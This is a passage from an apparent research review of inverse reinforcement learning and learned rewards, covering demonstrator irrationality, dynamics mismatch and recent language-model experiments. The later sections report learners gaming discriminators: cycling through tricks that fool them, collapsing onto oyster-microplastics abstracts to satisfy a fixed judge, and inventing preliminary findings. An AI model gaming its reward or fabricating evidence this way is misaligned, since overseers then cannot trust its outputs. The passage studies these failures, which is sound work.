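In each experiment, the method had to learn only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The rest of the reward was fixed, so the method could not learn a false penalty for cell 2. The experiments also compared the rewards directly and did not train policies in environments with new dynamics.

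Reward inference can suffer much more from a wrong model of the demonstrator's irrationality than from the irrationality itself. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this in random environments and a simulated driving task. They compared inference that used the correct model of an irrational demonstrator with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one example, a short-sighted demonstrator heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is beyond its planning horizon. A Boltzmann-rational agent would take this route only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality overestimates the bottom reward.

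### When the demonstrator acted in a different environment

A demonstrator can also behave perfectly in dynamics that differ from the learner's. For example, a learner might train on one car using recordings from another car. In AIRL's transfer test, by contrast, the learner trains in the demonstrator's environment and the dynamics change only afterwards.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied learners that try to match the demonstrator's state visits in their own environment. They compared a learner whose demonstrations came from the wrong environment with one whose demonstrations came from the right one. The difference in true reward is at most

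γ × R × d / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest absolute reward. The number d is the largest difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any state and action, summed over next states. If a passage in the maze fails 1% of the time for the demonstrator and never for the learner, d is 0.02 and the bound is 1.8. If the passage fails 5% of the time, the bound is 9, more than the 8.1 that an agent starting in cell 1 can lose.

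A three-state example shows how a learner can mistake the demonstrator's bad luck for intention. From the start, action 1 leads to a good state with reward 1 per step, and action 2 leads to a bad state with reward −1 per step. The agent then stays in the state it reaches. Action 1 always works in the learner's environment, but in the demonstrator's environment it leads to the bad state 10% of the time. The demonstrator always takes action 1, so it ends up in the bad state 10% of the time. To match these visits, the learner takes action 2 on 10% of its attempts. With γ = 0.9, this lowers its expected return from 9 to 7.2.

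The learned reward is still higher for the good state here, so a new policy trained without an entropy bonus would always take action 1. If action 1 failed 60% of the time, it would still be the demonstrator's better choice, but most demonstrations would end in the bad state. The learned reward would then be higher for the bad state, and a new policy would earn −9 instead of 9.

Viano and colleagues propose a robust version that trains the learner against an opponent. At each step, with probability 1 − α, the opponent acts in the learner's place and takes the worst available action. In the example with a 10% failure rate, setting α to 0.9 removes the loss. The opponent takes action 2 on 10% of attempts, which accounts for the demonstrator's visits to the bad state, so the learner can always take action 1. Choosing α requires a rough idea of how much the environments differ.

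The tests used five grid environments where noise sometimes sent the agent to a random cell. The noise level ranged from 0 to 20% for the demonstrator and from 0 to 10% for the learner. The standard method did worse as the difference between the two noise levels grew, while the robust version often performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward. When the demonstrator's noise was low, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. The main comparison uses the best-performing value of α, which a user couldn't select this way without the true reward. In a continuous grid environment, a related robust algorithm also beat its standard counterpart over five seeds.

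### Why simplicity does not separate goals from mistakes

A method could try to learn how the demonstrator chooses, rather than assume it, by looking for the simplest joint explanation of the demonstrator's choices and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued against this approach in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as showing that a preference for joint simplicity does not make it possible to learn both from a single data set.

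An explanation of behaviour has two parts, a reward and a rule for turning rewards into actions. Many combinations produce the habitual demonstrator's route through the maze, but their rewards lead to very different behaviour after the long route closes:

| Reward | How the demonstrator chooses | New agent trained on this reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in cell 3 | Seeks reward, apart from a habit | Goes through cell 2 to the goal |
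| 1 in cell 3, −10 in cell 2 | Optimally | Never enters cell 2 |
| −1 for any departure from the recorded actions | Optimally | Pushes against the new wall |
| 0 everywhere | Follows the route whatever the reward | Has no preference |
| −1 in cell 3 | Avoids reward, apart from a habit | Avoids the goal |

We can measure each explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. We can compute the demonstrator's policy from any complete explanation, so no complete explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But we can turn that program into an explanation by adding a few lines that say either "ignore the reward and do this" or "reward these actions and maximise". Both of these explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be, while a true account of a person's goals and habits may well be longer.

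Reversing the goal also makes the description of the demonstrator only slightly more complex. Someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative, and the second description has only two extra minus signs.

Demonstrations from more environments do not solve this problem by themselves, because the demonstrator's behaviour across all of them is a single larger policy, and the same argument applies to it. The results on identifying a reward from two environments avoid the problem by assuming that the demonstrator is soft-optimal in both.

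### Assumptions, other feedback and uncertainty

One response is to accept that inference needs assumptions about human reasoning and to improve them. AIRL already assumes soft-optimality, which rules out demonstrators who ignore or avoid reward. Researchers can add known biases to the model by hand or try to learn them. According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy and co-authors (2018) found that learning what a demonstrator believes about the dynamics made the inferred reward more accurate. Shah and co-authors (2019) tried to learn general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, but concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

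The observer can learn some of the ways a demonstrator departs from the method's assumptions by watching it on tasks where the reward is already known. If the demonstrator takes the long route around cell 2 in a practice maze where that cell is known to be harmless, the observer can attribute the detour to habit. The observer still has to assume that the demonstrator has the same habit in other mazes.

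Other kinds of feedback can also help. A habitual walker who sees both routes side by side may say that the short one is better, which contradicts the supposed dislike of cell 2. But interpreting the answer requires a model of how people answer, and that model can also be wrong, for instance about which options the person had in mind. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and co-authors showing that this mistake can be catastrophic in some cases. Asking can still help because a habit of movement need not affect a person's judgement, so demonstrations and answers are less likely to share the same error.

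A third response is to consider several rewards instead of committing to one. Suppose that after the long route closes, the agent considers two possibilities, the true reward and the one with −10 in cell 2. Walking to the goal loses 0.9 under the second reward, staying away loses 8.1 under the true reward, and neither loses anything otherwise. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss goes to the goal 90% of the time, which limits its expected loss to 0.81.

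This works only if the true reward is among the candidates. A method that assumes an optimal demonstrator rules out the true reward, because the detour is a mistake under that reward. The agent therefore has to be uncertain about how the demonstrator chooses as well as what the demonstrator wants. But it can't give every possibility equal weight. If it weights the true reward and its reverse equally, walking to the goal is worth 8.1 under the true reward and −8.1 under the reverse. The average is zero, so the agent has no reason to move.

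## Do adversarially learned rewards carry over to new tasks in language models?

Researchers have barely tested whether adversarially learned rewards carry over to new tasks in language models. In recent experiments, these rewards improved the language models that trained alongside them, and some also helped to pick better answers from other models. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by training a new policy on the finished reward, but the main experiments in four papers from 2025 and 2026 leave out this test.

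### Text as a decision process

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. The dynamics are deterministic and the same for every prompt and model. (A model that uses tools or talks with a person also receives text it did not write, which makes the dynamics less predictable.) A change of environment therefore means new prompts, a new type of problem or a new model to train.

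Shaping included in the reward for actions ruins transfer when an action no longer leads where it used to. This problem doesn't arise in language models, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. Even the f of basic AIRL, which copies the demonstrator, would be an adequate reward for training a new model on the prompts that the demonstrations cover.

AIRL's recovery theorem still gives no guarantee, because text fails the decomposability condition. Each text has only one predecessor, which is the same text without its last token. "The answer is 5" and "The answer is 6" are linked because they share the predecessor "The answer is". No chain of links connects either of them to "The answer must be 5", because such a chain never leaves the group of texts that differ only in their last token. (Finished texts have to remain separate states, since a state-only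 reward could not score them otherwise.)

Making the reward depend only on the state is also ineffective for language models, because the state is the text so far, including the token just chosen. A state-only reward can therefore equal the log-probability that the demonstrator gave to that token, in which case the reward again encodes the copied policy.

The demonstrations also don't determine the rewards of partial texts. Without discounting, we can add any number to the reward of a partial text and subtract it from the rewards of all its one-token continuations. This changes the rewards of individual steps but not the total for any finished answer, so a model trained on the total behaves the same way.

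New prompts are a bigger problem. Texts that start from different prompts never reach the same state, so demonstrations for one prompt don't by themselves constrain the rewards for another. Any transfer depends on how the reward network generalises. That network is usually a language model itself, so how it generalises also depends on what it learned in pretraining, before it saw any demonstrations.

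### Improving the model that trains with the reward

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to the original method. It uses AIRL's discriminator formula and treats each reasoning step as an action, but has no separate shaping term. Most of the demonstrations are the model's own solutions that reached the right answer, and the model also receives a direct reward for correct answers.

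Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use worked solutions from people or stronger models, with a discriminator that scores individual tokens. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use one language model as both learner and discriminator. As discriminator, the model compares the learner's answer with the demonstrator's and either picks out the demonstrator's or labels the pair a tie. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, train a separate discriminator that receives the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, and use its output D as the reward.

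The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out questions. In language-model research, cloning is called supervised fine-tuning. A checker is a program that tests whether an answer is correct.

| Task | Cloning | Learned reward | Reward from a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (Jin and colleagues) | – | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| Grade-school maths (Fanconi and colleagues) | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
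| Arithmetic puzzles (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Harder maths (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Four-digit multiplication (Bou and colleagues) | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Formulas of molecules (Bou and colleagues) | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

The learned reward usually came close to the checker and sometimes beat it. One possible reason is that a checker gives no guidance when all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, whereas a discriminator can still score some of them higher than others. Bou and colleagues suggest this explanation for the molecules, but they also trained longer with the learned reward than with the checker. Cloning probably failed at multiplication because the demonstrations contain only the product, so the clone had to answer without any intermediate steps.

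The grade-school result is among the best in its paper. Fanconi and colleagues tried three models on three datasets. When they took the best of three versions of the reward for each combination, the learned reward beat cloning in seven of the nine.

These rewards depend on information beyond the demonstrations. Jin and colleagues need a checker to select the solutions that serve as demonstrations. Fanconi and colleagues label the learner's solution as good if it reaches the same final answer as the demonstrator's, which for such questions is almost the same as checking it. In a coding version of the arithmetic puzzles, Bou and colleagues give the discriminator instructions that state what a valid solution is. The learner's average score was also higher with a larger discriminator, at 0.72 with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.88 with 32 billion. A larger model is presumably better at arithmetic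 before this training, so part of what looks like a reward learned from examples may be prior knowledge.

### Ranking answers from other models

A learned reward can also be used to choose among answers written by another model. Jin and colleagues took 64 solutions per question from a weaker mathematics model that was not used to train the reward. Choosing among them with the reward raised accuracy from 7.2% to 24.1% on AMC (83 competition questions) and from 28.6% to 46.6% on MATH500 (500 questions).

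Most of this gain does not depend on the adversarial method. The best of three reward models from other groups reached 23.0% and 44.2% on the same solutions, and the difference on AMC is about one question. The selection rule also adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer, which favors frequent answers. Majority voting might therefore have achieved much of the improvement, but Jin and colleagues do not report it for this model. They did find that the reward beat majority voting on solutions from their own trained model.

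Their rule scores each solution by its lowest step reward, which the demonstrations do not determine. Suppose the two steps of solution A earn 0.4 and 0.6, and those of solution B earn 0.3 and 0.3, so A has the higher total and the higher minimum. If we add 0.5 to the reward for A's first step and subtract 0.5 from the reward for every possible next step, A's total stays at 1 but its lowest step reward falls to 0.1, so the rule prefers B.

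Fanconi and colleagues ran the broadest transfer test. They trained rewards based on two language models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, on each of three datasets, which covered grade-school maths, medical questions and a mix of academic subjects. For each question in all three datasets, they used each reward to pick one of 16 answers from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B. All 18 combinations of reward and test dataset did better than a random pick, with gains of up to 13.0 percentage points on datasets the reward had not been trained on. This is direct evidence that part of the learned reward carries over to new types of question.

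A random pick is a weak baseline, however. In a separate comparison, choosing by reward worked best with only a few answers, but majority voting improved as the number of answers grew, and a vote weighted by the reward did best overall. The transfer results don't include voting, so they don't show how much the reward adds to voting on an unfamiliar dataset.

In the same paper, Fanconi and colleagues tested whether the reward can locate a mistake by inserting one error into a correct solution and looking for the largest drop in reward. In the version that scores every fifteenth token, the largest drop came within seven tokens of the error in 66% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, 13 to 30 percentage points above chance. Demonstrations alone could not determine such step-by-step scores, but they had also trained the discriminator on solutions with deliberate errors. The test errors were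 changed numbers and swapped operators, both of which were among the training errors, so the result may not extend to other kinds of mistakes.

Ranking is also a much easier test of a learned reward than training. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong but earns more reward than any correct answer, a set of 16 answers to be ranked has a 0.16% chance of containing one. The multiplication runs of Bou and colleagues sampled about three million answers. Around 300 of those would be wrong answers of this kind, and each would push the model being trained towards producing more.

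### Rewards that follow style or lose their meaning

The simplest discriminator, which only separates the demonstrator's text from the learner's, tends to learn style. Fanconi and colleagues compared labelling text by its source, as AIRL does, with their own labelling on grade-school maths. With AIRL's labels, the reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18, and the model trained on it solved 31% of the problems. Labelling solutions by their final answers raised the correlation to 0.47 and the share of problems solved to 56%. Adding the deliberate errors raised the correlation with correctness to 0.54 and lowered the correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

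Scoring every token gave the learner more feedback but often made training less stable. Qwen2.5-7B solved 38.4% of the grade-school problems with this version of the reward, far below the 70.1% from cloning. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

Cai and colleagues observed the learner cycling through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the discriminator. As in the robot experiments, the discriminator lost the ability to detect strategies that the learner had given up. Cai and colleagues therefore drew half of the discriminator's comparisons from earlier answers. Without this step, their smallest model's accuracy on the harder maths fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. On poetry, the rewards oscillated throughout training, and GPT-5 rated the trained model's poem above the human one 25% of the time. Cai and colleagues also note that the discriminator may score vastly different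 answers highly at different points in training. A saved reward would then depend on when training stopped.

Their method is also hard to reuse because, during training, the discriminator scores an answer by comparing it with the demonstrator's answer to the same question. Training a new model this way on new questions would require demonstrations for those questions too. The discriminator can also compare two of the learner's own answers, and using it to choose among 16 of them in a knockout tournament raised the smallest model's accuracy on the harder maths from 41.3% to 53.6%. But this again tests only how well the discriminator ranks answers, and those answers came from the model that trained with the reward.

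A reward for resembling the demonstrations can also favour unwanted outputs. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. When biomedical researchers saw one real and one generated abstract, they mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. The later abstracts support their hypotheses with preliminary findings, which the model must have invented because it had only the title. The discriminator had no way to check these findings.

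### What a fixed reward can do to a new model

When a new model trains on a finished reward, the discriminator no longer adapts. In the closest experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts that a fixed judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, would take for real ones. They told Haiku that the real abstracts were biomedical and showed it a real one next to each generated one. The model's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, and the model had not learned to write biomedical abstracts. With a discriminator that kept training on the model's latest output, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and their topics stayed varied.

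Haiku had not trained on the reference abstracts, so this failure doesn't prove that a finished discriminator would fail the same way. The multiplication task would allow a direct test, because a program can check every answer. An experimenter could freeze the discriminator that led to 94.9% accuracy, train a fresh model on its reward alone, and see whether the new model matches that accuracy. Repeating this with five-digit numbers would test the reward on problems the demonstrations never covered.
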